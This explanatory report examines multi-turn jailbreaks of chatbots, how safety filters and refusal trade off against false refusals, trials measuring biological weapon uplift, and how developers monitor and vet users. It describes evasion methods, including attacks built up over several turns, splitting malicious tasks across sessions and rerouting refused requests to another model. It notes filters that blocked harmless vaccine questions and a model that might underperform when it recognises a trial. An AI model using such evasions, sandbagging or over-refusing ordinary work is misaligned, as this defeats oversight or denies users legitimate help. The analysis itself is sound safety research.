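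An unrelated method with the same name, *TRACE* (2026), shows that extra safety can make a model refuse many more safe prompts. Moving from its gentlest to its strongest setting reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 31.32 to 23.63 per cent, but raised the refusal rate for safe prompts from 12.15 to 47.52 per cent. On average, false refusals rose by more than four percentage points for each point cut from the attack success rate.

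### Separate labels for intent and content

A single verdict on a conversation combines two judgments, what the user is trying to do and whether anything harmful has appeared. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, by Cisco researchers Berlin and Swanda (2026), proposes a separate label for each. Both labels apply to the whole conversation. Intent means an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and content means harmful material anywhere in the conversation. If there is harmful intent but no harmful content, somebody tried to get help and the model refused. If both are present and the model supplied the material, a safeguard has failed.

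If a reply contains something that no member of the public should receive, a good filter can block it by reading the reply alone, however innocent the five messages before it looked. The filter needs the earlier turns when the same reply would be acceptable for one purpose but not another, or when it becomes dangerous only in combination with previous replies. Biology has many such cases.

Berlin and Swanda wrote a detailed rulebook for each category of harm, with more than 300 lines for harassment. Six language models then labelled 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations per category, once using a one-paragraph definition and once using the rulebook. With the short definition, the other models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on about 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the rulebook, three of the stronger models disagreed with it on fewer than 3 per 1,000. The largest improvement was 57-fold, from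 22.9 to 0.4 disagreements per 1,000.

Consistent labels can still be wrong, since models can share the same mistakes. The study covered harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, so it does not show how well the method would work for biology. A rulebook for biology would need rulings on many legitimate uses of dangerous knowledge. Berlin and Swanda warn that customers switch off a system that blocks too many legitimate conversations.

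The disagreements that remained are the most relevant to Cisco's result. The three strongest models still had 191 disagreements between them, and the researchers found that most of those they sampled were ambiguous. A person could settle these only by deciding in advance how suspicious to be of the user. The earlier example did this by assuming that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Someone who assumed one in 1,000 would put the chance of a harmful purpose after the same five messages at about 20 per cent instead of 2.4 per cent. A more detailed definition of harm can't resolve that difference, so the developer has to choose how much suspicion to build in.

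### Whether refusal or a filter failed

The Next Web reported in July that Cisco had bypassed the chatbots' "safety guardrails", which could mean the models' own refusals, separate filters or both. The difference matters because the model always receives the earlier turns, so if it refuses a request at the first turn but grants it at the fifth, missing context can't be the reason.

Cisco's May study is mainly evidence about refusal, because Conley and Chang tested the models without product filters. Most of the models failed more often in conversations than on single messages, which suggests a weakness in trained refusal. The study can't show that filters check too little of a conversation, because it didn't compare a filter that checks one message with one that checks the whole conversation.

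Refusal evidently failed in the successful July conversations too, assuming the chatbots should have withheld the information. A filter may also have failed, depending on which filters, if any, were running.

| Filter in use | What a successful attack would mean |
|---|---|
| None for this subject | Only refusal failed |
| One that reads each message or reply separately | The filter may have read too little |
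| One that reads the whole conversation | The filter had the evidence but scored it below the blocking threshold |

Each case calls for a different remedy. In the first, the developer could add a filter, and in the second it could give the filter more of the conversation, as Anthropic did with its exchange classifier. In the third, where more text would not help, the developer would have to retrain the filter or lower the threshold, which would probably mean more false refusals. Cisco's general advice in May to add protection outside the model is incomplete because it does not distinguish between these cases. The guard models in AgentHazard received every step of the instructions and still missed most of the harmful tasks.

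The companies could find out which case applies without publishing any dangerous text. Their logs should show whether a filter ran and what score it gave. They could also run the filter on the saved transcripts twice, first on each message and reply separately and then on the full conversation. If the filter blocked only the full conversation, the original check failed because it covered too little of the conversation at once.

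### Why refusal might fail more often in conversation

One explanation for the weakness in refusal is that developers train it mostly on single requests. A model would then have plenty of practice with harmful requests that arrive complete in one message, but little with those that develop gradually. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) provides some support, since training models that handle both images and text on dialogues of one to ten turns closed the gap between their single-turn and multi-turn safety.

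Miah and colleagues' training on conversations also helped against single prompts, cutting a strong automated attacker's success rate within three attempts from 67.5 to 11.7 per cent. The training may just have made the model safer overall, so the results are weak evidence that a lack of practice with conversations caused the original gap.

Another possibility is that the model's earlier replies influence its later ones. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied three model families on six datasets and found that a model's earlier behaviour in a conversation tends to persist. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that changing the earlier dialogue altered how often models complied with the same final request, and that inserting a refusal made them comply less.

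The effect is not always large. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a detector for the internal signal associated with refusal. It fired on 93 per cent of harmful requests sent alone and 89.5 per cent of those that followed one harmless exchange on a related topic. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), researchers had an agent play a bank's trading desk and showed it old replies from a real bank as if they were its own. This had no clear effect on whether the agent joined in improper trades, but it more than doubled how often the agent agreed to them in words. The increase in verbal agreement is worrying for chatbots, because users come to them for text.

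A conversation also gives the attacker extra attempts, which alone could explain much of the increase in Cisco's May figures for several models. Miah and colleagues' tests on the undefended Llama model support this explanation. An automated attacker that sent only single prompts succeeded on 81.7 per cent of requests within five attempts, while the seven conversational methods averaged 74.9 per cent.

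About 61 per cent of all Ozmen and Majumdar's attacks succeeded within the first five turns. Of the conversations that continued, 21.9 per cent succeeded in the sixth, seventh or eighth turn. The average chance of success was therefore about 17 per cent per turn in the first five turns and 8 per cent in the next three. If resistance wore down steadily and every request were equally difficult, the chance per turn should rise. It probably fell because the easier requests succeeded early and left the harder ones. Some models may still have weakened over a conversation, but the overall figures do not show it. Success within five turns was common against these open-weight models, so the speed of Cisco's attacks in July is not surprising in itself.

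Some requests in *MT-JailBench* (2026) still failed after 15 rounds, so extra attempts have limits. Conversation may also help only particular kinds of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested attacks meant to make AI agents send unauthorized payments. One family of attacks succeeded 112 times in about 2,180 multi-turn attempts and once in about as many single-turn attempts, while the other families showed little or no difference. The average success rate for multi-turn attacks can therefore depend heavily on one family. None of these explanations accounts for the opposite pattern in Amazon's models in the May study.

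Researchers could separate the explanations by keeping the final request the same and changing only what comes before it.

| Comparison | Explanation supported if the second condition succeeds more often |
|---|---|
| One attempt alone, or several in new conversations | Extra attempts |
| Alone, or after several harmless turns on other subjects | Training mostly on single requests |
| After earlier turns with neutral replies, or with the model's real replies | Influence of earlier replies |

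More than one explanation may be right, so the size of each difference would matter as well as its direction. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a design of this kind, comparing a request made with no lead-up to the same request made after either a warm-up or an earlier refusal.

Cisco may already have some of the necessary data. Conley and Chang say they recorded conversation depth, but they do not give success rates by turn. Those rates would show whether each model became more likely to comply as the conversation went on, although Cisco would have to account for easier requests succeeding first. For the July tests, Cisco could take the last message of each successful conversation, reword it where necessary to make sense by itself, and send it to the same chatbot version in a new conversation. If the chatbot gave the same answer, the earlier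 turns were not needed to get it.

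## Whether the answers would help someone make a weapon

If a chatbot gives out information that it should have withheld, its safeguards have failed, but that doesn't necessarily make anyone more dangerous. The information may be wrong, easy to find elsewhere, or useless to someone who can't do the laboratory work. A chatbot could also help an attacker without any safeguard failing, by answering a long series of questions that its developer allows.

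Testers measure access to information and uplift differently. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of biology prompts, measures access by testing whether a model refuses direct requests. With OpenAI's filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99 per cent of the safe ones, according to SecureBio. To measure uplift, researchers have to find out what people can do with the information.

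### How researchers measure uplift

In an uplift trial, researchers give the same task to two groups, one that can use AI and one that has only ordinary sources such as a search engine. Experts or laboratory instruments then score the results, ideally without any indication of which group produced them. Uplift is either the difference, *p* − *q*, or the ratio, *p* / *q*, where *p* is the success rate with AI and *q* is the rate without it. An increase from 1 to 3 per cent triples the success rate but adds only two successes per hundred people. If the weapon could kill thousands, two more successes could still matter a great deal.

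How much AI helps also depends on who uses it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that people working alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organized groups can pool their skills and use the information. States may gain less in relative terms because they already have experts. The review advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work.

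### Trials with written plans

In a trial that Anthropic described in September 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the people who used Claude 4 models and found substantially fewer critical failures in their plans. Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies, because a written plan doesn't test whether someone can get the materials, do the work or persist when it goes wrong.

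Amazon got a different result with a larger trial and a stricter rule. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports on 527 non-experts who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The 139 in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some used a search engine, some an unreleased AI model, and some a search engine on the first day and the model on the second. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed.

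The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 per cent of the scoring scale, both for people who started from scratch and for people who revised an existing plan. Biology did not meet this standard and showed the least uplift of the four fields. This result does not rule out some uplift, because a model that greatly helped beginners write a first plan but did little to improve a finished one would also fail.

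The experts also rated the model's biology instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19 per cent of cases. Good answers therefore did not lead to materially better plans, which is a reason for caution about any transcript that impresses an expert, including Cisco's.

The AI company Reflection ran a much smaller trial before releasing its Beam model in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to write a laboratory plan in five hours with no other sources. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, so the task was too hard to reveal a moderate advantage for either model. Because everyone had AI, the trial also can't show whether either model was more useful than the internet. It does suggest that five hours with a recent model doesn't make most novices competent planners.

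### From computer tasks to the laboratory

The largest measured gains come from work people can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those who could use models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

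The novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, so many novices were not getting the best out of the models. Cisco's researchers question chatbots for a living, so they could probably get more out of one than a typical novice could.

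Almost 90 per cent of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so access was not their main obstacle.

The best evidence on physical work comes from Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks, three of which represented the main steps in making a virus. They had safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out which supplies they needed.

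Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three main tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the individual steps, even when they didn't finish. The researchers combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

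The trial is weaker evidence against uplift than the main result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few participants succeeded in either group that they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their results still make it unlikely that the models of that time had a very large effect on ordinary laboratory tasks.

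The AI developers had switched off their safety filters for the trial, so the AI group faced fewer restrictions than the public would. Its members sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the eight weeks, though some hardly used the models. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and a novice may not recognize the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

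### What newer models may change

Developers have since released much stronger models than those in the two 2025 experiments. On a virology test where experts averaged 22.1 per cent, OpenAI reported 55.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reported 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models may make fewer of the factual mistakes that held back participants in that study, but higher test scores do not measure how much better a novice would do in the lab.

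Anthropic's own tests suggest that experts may benefit more. Biologists who used Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insights that only a few experts in the world could provide. Some of the model's figures were guesses, and its scaling calculations could be wrong by a factor of ten. People who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward.

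A defensive exercise suggests larger gains for people who already have training. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, worked on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' work from that of the general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise had no group working without AI, so this is their opinion and not a measurement of how much the model helped.

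Such findings are hard for outsiders to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that Anthropic's expert uplift trials follow no common standard and that nobody else can replicate them. A model that recognizes a trial may also underperform and so look less dangerous than it is.

### The scientists' transcripts

In April 2026, The New York Times reported on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had given scientists information about biological weapons. The Star's reprint, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, describes conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as well as David Relman's test of a chatbot he could not name. Relman said it had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Its maker added some safeguards afterwards, but Relman considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, wants the companies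 to withhold much more biological information from everyone except approved users.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One, the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn, thought the practical advice in some transcripts could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could carry out the work but was concerned about experienced people. Another scientist thought one long answer was partly inaccurate but could still help an attacker significantly.

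All three companies replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said that an earlier Gemini model had produced Esvelt's chats and that its own biologists had found the information public and harmless. It also said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests in the transcripts. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that text that sounds plausible is different from what a person would need to act. OpenAI said that one of the ChatGPT examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

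Sanderford's distinction is sound, and the laboratory trial supports it. Google's point about public information is weaker, because a chatbot can collect scattered facts, leave out the misleading ones and answer follow-up questions. Anthropic gave this in 2025 as a reason to expect AI to be more useful than a website. OpenAI's reply is a claim about uplift, but the article mentions no trial to support it. The scientists didn't compare what people could do with and without the answers either. Both sides relied on expert judgment, and the companies also had an interest in the outcome.

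### Ordinary users' questions to ChatGPT

The July reports included real-world cases. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to Pearl's summary of the Wall Street Journal's article. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. ChatGPT gave some users instructions that a high-school student could follow. Experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some of them "deadly accurate".

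OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real.

These conversations are more worrying than a researcher's test in one respect, because some users may have meant harm. But even an accurate answer adds to a user's ability to make a weapon only if they could not easily have found it elsewhere. Pearl's article suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots.

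The verdict is harder to interpret because the conversations covered both poisons and biological weapons. Poisoning one person can take far less skill than producing a biological weapon, so an accurate answer about a poison might be more useful in practice to a novice. It is unclear from the coverage which kind of conversation the experts found so accurate.

### What the developers' risk ratings mean

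OpenAI and Anthropic each use two main levels for biological risk. The lower covers help with known weapons, and the higher covers help with new weapons that would normally require rare expertise.

| Developer and level | What the model could do | Latest rating in the companies' September 2026 safety reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help to create a known severe threat | GPT-6 Astra treated as High |
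| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people | Not reached by GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Mythos 5.1 treated as CB-1 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon with catastrophic potential | Not reached by Mythos 5.1 |

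OpenAI has also applied the High rating to ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and all three GPT-5.6 models. The rating is a precaution and does not mean a novice has succeeded in making anything. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent the rating in 2025, it acknowledged it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

The rating for GPT-6 Astra was also cautious. OpenAI compared the model with experts on four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and it passed the threshold on three. It passed one of those only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, since a model might know what it declines to say. This raised Astra's score from 63 per cent to 90 per cent, above the 80 per cent threshold. OpenAI wrote that laboratory trials might eventually change its conclusion.

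Anthropic is less certain about its higher level, CB-2. It called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of that level "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objected that much of the decision depended on human tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Anthropic released a successor in November, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* warns that models at this level are capable enough in biology for someone to misuse them to create dangerous weapons.

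Google also has a safety framework with risk thresholds. But Gupta and colleagues point out that developers define and test such thresholds in substantially different ways, so a rating from one company has no exact equivalent at another.

A safeguard failure is more serious in a model with one of these ratings, because the model may be able to give real help. But a model rated High can still give a vague or incorrect reply, so the rating does not show that any particular answer would help.

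### What it would take to measure uplift from Cisco's replies

The July result, as reported, measures access to restricted text. A five-turn conversation also provides far less help than the AI group had in the laboratory trial. Members of that group sent hundreds of prompts on average, and only four of the 77 completed the main tasks. An attacker who gets past the safeguards once may be able to do so repeatedly, but would still need to make the biology work in practice.

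Cisco could learn more from the replies without running a new trial. It could ask outside biologists to score them alongside material that novices had found with a search engine in the same amount of time, without telling the biologists which was which. If the chatbots' replies scored no higher, the safeguards would still have failed, but there would be little reason to think the failure had made anyone more dangerous. Higher scores would justify a trial of whether people could do more with the replies than with the search results.

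## August to December 2026: watching accounts, and access for scientists

Someone seeking serious help with a biological weapon would probably need far more than five turns, so they would likely leave evidence across many conversations. In September 2026 Anthropic published some of what it had found by tracking such evidence. It was also enrolling biologists in a program that gives approved users looser filters.

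### Work spread over many conversations

A conversation-level filter starts afresh with each conversation, so it can combine evidence from messages within one chat but not across several. In *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, found criminals dividing malicious work among sessions so that no single request appeared harmful.

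Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a buyer at a Moscow design bureau, who used Claude to obtain goods that were probably for Russian government and defence customers. The requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed mundane, but the buyer's briefings to a director openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. A filter that checked each conversation separately might have caught the briefings, but it would probably have let the requests for quotes through. A reviewer who can see the whole account can read those requests alongside the briefings.

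### From a flag to a ban

Account review often begins when a filter flags a message. A flag by itself is weak evidence. In the earlier example, only one in 42 users flagged on all five messages had a harmful purpose. Developers therefore usually check the flagged material again before they act.

Anthropic's search of its contractors' unfiltered chats flagged 1,197 transcripts. After staff set aside those from Anthropic's own teams and from safety tests, 62 remained, about 5 per cent.

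According to The Next Web, staff also read 30 of the 378 safety-test transcripts, chosen at random. This was a sensible check, because an attacker might have disguised misuse as testing. But if 5 per cent of the supposed tests had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five.

The system had kept no log of flagged messages, so the search was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It is also preparing a system that would run automated checks on prompts and replies stored in the customer's own infrastructure. A drug company might prefer this to leaving confidential research with a supplier.

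### Five research projects that used Claude

The September report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no company had publicly shared such evidence before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries. In every case, the users had got round Anthropic's ban on access from countries it does not serve.

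| Research | What the biology filter did | What the wider investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing a virus | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application | A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military links |
| How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Thousands of messages over several weeks |
| How a family of viruses evades immunity | Did not block it | More than a dozen unrelated customers behind one account |
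| Designing molecules based on venoms | Blocked little | Links to a state-supported research programme |
| Redesigning toxins | Blocked little | Links to a national programme, and progress reports that kept the toxin's identity vague |

Much of the information in the last column could not have come from a single conversation. In the enhanced virus case, the filter had already blocked the requests. Staff investigated further because the research was planned for a military institute. They traced the requests to a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude. Its developer had arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude refused. The grant application alone would not have revealed the other customers or this arrangement.

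Anthropic banned the accounts in May and shared its findings with government authorities and the AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same research, and these documents emphasized that the changes to the virus removed functions instead of adding them. Anthropic inferred that the scientists had gone beyond a funding proposal. A reviewer who saw only the later documents would have had less reason to worry.

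The platform also shows how little one company can do alone. A ban at Anthropic doesn't remove a user from a competitor's service, and a competitor that receives only the diverted requests may not know that Claude has already refused them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that working more closely with experts and governments could help surface problems "that no single organization could catch alone".

An account may also contain the work of several people. The customers behind the account used for immune evasion research exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. A reviewer looking for a pattern in such an account would find a mixture of unrelated projects, and a ban would cut off all the customers. If one person uses several accounts, no single account contains the whole pattern.

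The researcher studying the animal virus used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weaker models that Anthropic had left without biology filters. The company described their help as primarily clerical, although it included work on the study's design. The case somewhat supports the decision to leave weaker models unfiltered, but the company assessed the help itself, and the researcher found the models useful enough to keep using them for weeks.

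Some coverage gave Anthropic's filters too much credit. The headline of an Associated Press article on ABC7 Chicago, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), could suggest that the company stopped the work before Claude helped. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes "five concerning chats" that the company voluntarily blocked. In three of the five cases, however, the filter blocked little or nothing, and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards. Two of the cases alone involved thousands of messages.

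Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. The count is weak evidence about users in general, because the search covered only institutions that Anthropic already associated with those states and would have missed any user whose affiliation it had not recognized.

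Outsiders cannot verify most of this, as with Cisco's July tests. Anthropic chose cases that were notable and novel rather than typical. It also concluded from them that advanced biology should be available only through programmes for trusted users, which it was setting up at the time.

### Intent, and whether to tell the authorities

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. The venom project had a stated therapeutic goal, and the toxin researcher also described the work mostly in therapeutic terms. That researcher's instruction to keep the progress reports vague might have been an attempt to hide something dangerous, or a normal precaution with unpublished work.

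A user may not know what their research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Even a filter that judged intentions perfectly would not flag such a scientist. Anthropic therefore argues that developers need to consider who the user is and which institution the work is for, as well as what the messages contain.

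Account review still required difficult judgements. Anthropic said it banned the users in the venom and toxin cases because they had evaded its regional restrictions. If the same scientists had worked in a country where Claude was available, the company would have had to decide whether the research itself justified a ban.

Companies also decide when to involve the authorities. Of the biology cases, Anthropic specifically mentions telling governments about only one, the platform. OpenAI did not report the ChatGPT users it had banned for asking about poisons and biological weapons.

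A law requiring companies to report biological threats would have to specify which cases to report. If it covered only clear evidence of harmful intent, it would probably have excluded all five of Anthropic's cases. Requiring companies to report any research with potential for misuse would expose many innocent scientists to investigation, and Anthropic fears that even naming the scientists in its report could put them at risk. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are now expected to make such value judgements "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

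### When filters stop ordinary work

The near-total block on biology questions at the launch of Claude Fable 5 became a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the retrained filter sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

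For every 100 requests that would have triggered the filter before, about 15 now would. The announcement doesn't include a figure for harmful requests that the new filter misses. Anthropic wrote only that the filter still generally triggered on harmful material and on research with potential for misuse, so it is hard to judge whether the change reduced protection. If nearly all the requests that now get through are questions about symptoms and test results, any reduction may be very small.

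Filters can also get in the way during an outbreak. In June, the CDC (2026), the US public-health agency, announced the end of its response to a hantavirus outbreak. In May, the forum user pell reported in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that Claude Opus 4.7 had paused a chat after a question about how to develop a vaccine against the virus. Claude's interface offered to continue with Sonnet 4.

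This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how often the filters hindered people working on the outbreak. But the offer of Sonnet 4 shows a weakness in sending blocked requests to a less capable model. The person asking about a vaccine got a worse tool when a better one might have been useful, while the researcher studying an animal virus ended up on the same model and carried on for weeks.

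Across scientific work as a whole, the safeguards now seem to reduce performance only slightly. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The test isn't limited to biology, however, so the loss for a virologist could be much larger than the 0.7-point average.

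### Who gets looser filters

After the August update, Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Fable 5 was unsuitable for professional biology or drug development. Developers have tried to serve scientists in these fields by checking who they are.

Anthropic has exempted some customers from its biology filters since 2025. It vetted them by hand, checking each organization's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. By November 2026 life scientists could apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with filters that permit more biology. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by August, when it published *Expanding support for scientists*, which described its work with the US government on access to the Mythos models.

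The same announcement offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for research groups led by verified academics or scientists at non-profit institutions. Biologists and chemists with these subscriptions were still limited to the Opus models and subject to Fable's restrictions. However, according to Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*, individual projects likely to run into the biology filters may be eligible for an exemption.

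OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI chooses them partly on their biosafety and security controls. Limiting access to these institutions gives OpenAI an organization to hold responsible if something goes wrong, but it probably favours large companies and universities over small laboratories, whose work may be equally legitimate.

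### The risk that verification adds

Such a scheme concentrates the danger in a small group of trusted accounts. Suppose 100 people who want to misuse a model apply for access, and the ordinary filters would stop 95 of them. Even if vetting rejects 90, the other 10 can all get dangerous help if they then face no filters. Four or five of the rejected applicants would also get past the filters on ordinary accounts. The number who can get dangerous help therefore rises from 5 to 14 or 15.

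Real schemes should do better than this. Anthropic loosens its filters for approved biologists rather than removing every filter, and many attackers would be reluctant to submit to an identity check. But the example shows why monitoring has to continue after approval. Monitoring would have to stop 95 per cent of the approved attackers to bring the total back down to 5, the same share as the filters it replaced.

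An attacker can also try to get into an organization that has already passed the check, or use stolen credentials. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have found a job with one of the contractors whose staff used Claude without biology filters. In one of the cybercrime cases in Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for roughly three weeks. A key belonging to an approved virologist would be more valuable to someone seeking help with a weapon.

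State programmes are the hardest case. The researcher studying the animal virus worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and others in the report had state support. Checks on credentials and laboratory safety would not necessarily exclude them, because they may be who they claim to be. A developer can refuse service to whole countries, as Anthropic does, but the five cases show that people get round this.

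### Results for newer models

The models in Cisco's May study are now several generations old, so its rates are a poor guide to what a user would face in December. Developers' later safety reports only partly replace them. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5, which receives Fable 5's blocked biology requests, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests covering its usage policy, child safety and users' wellbeing. It also had one of the lowest false-refusal rates of any recent Claude model.

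In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, and its value depends on how hard people had tried to find one. Fable 5.1's filters triggered on fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but on more than Opus 5's did.

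None of these results measures how often an attacker can obtain prohibited biological information over several turns. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 doesn't give that figure either, but it does report a score of 85.1 per cent on a protein-design test, up from 79.1 for Mythos 5.1. It is therefore easier to track the model's usefulness in biology across versions than its resistance to multi-turn attacks like those Cisco reportedly carried out in July.

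### Claude Mythos as Cisco's attacker

Cisco may eventually be able to supply better figures. Its plan to use Claude Mythos in AI Defense is a form of restricted access that controls the task as well as the user. Chang and Varakantam explain that a customer describes in plain language what to test for. Cisco's software then studies the target system, devises attacks and revises them in response to the replies. For this, Mythos supplies ideas and turns them into specific messages. Customers choose the target and the objective, but cannot send their own requests to Mythos.

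This arrangement would be hard to copy for biologists, who need to ask questions nobody has anticipated. It works for security testing because the job is narrow and the customer must have permission to test the target.

A stronger attacker would also make Cisco's next results harder to compare with its earlier ones. If Mythos replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker in the November 2025 study, success rates could rise even if the models under test had become safer. Cisco would need to run both attackers against the same models to measure whether safeguards had improved.
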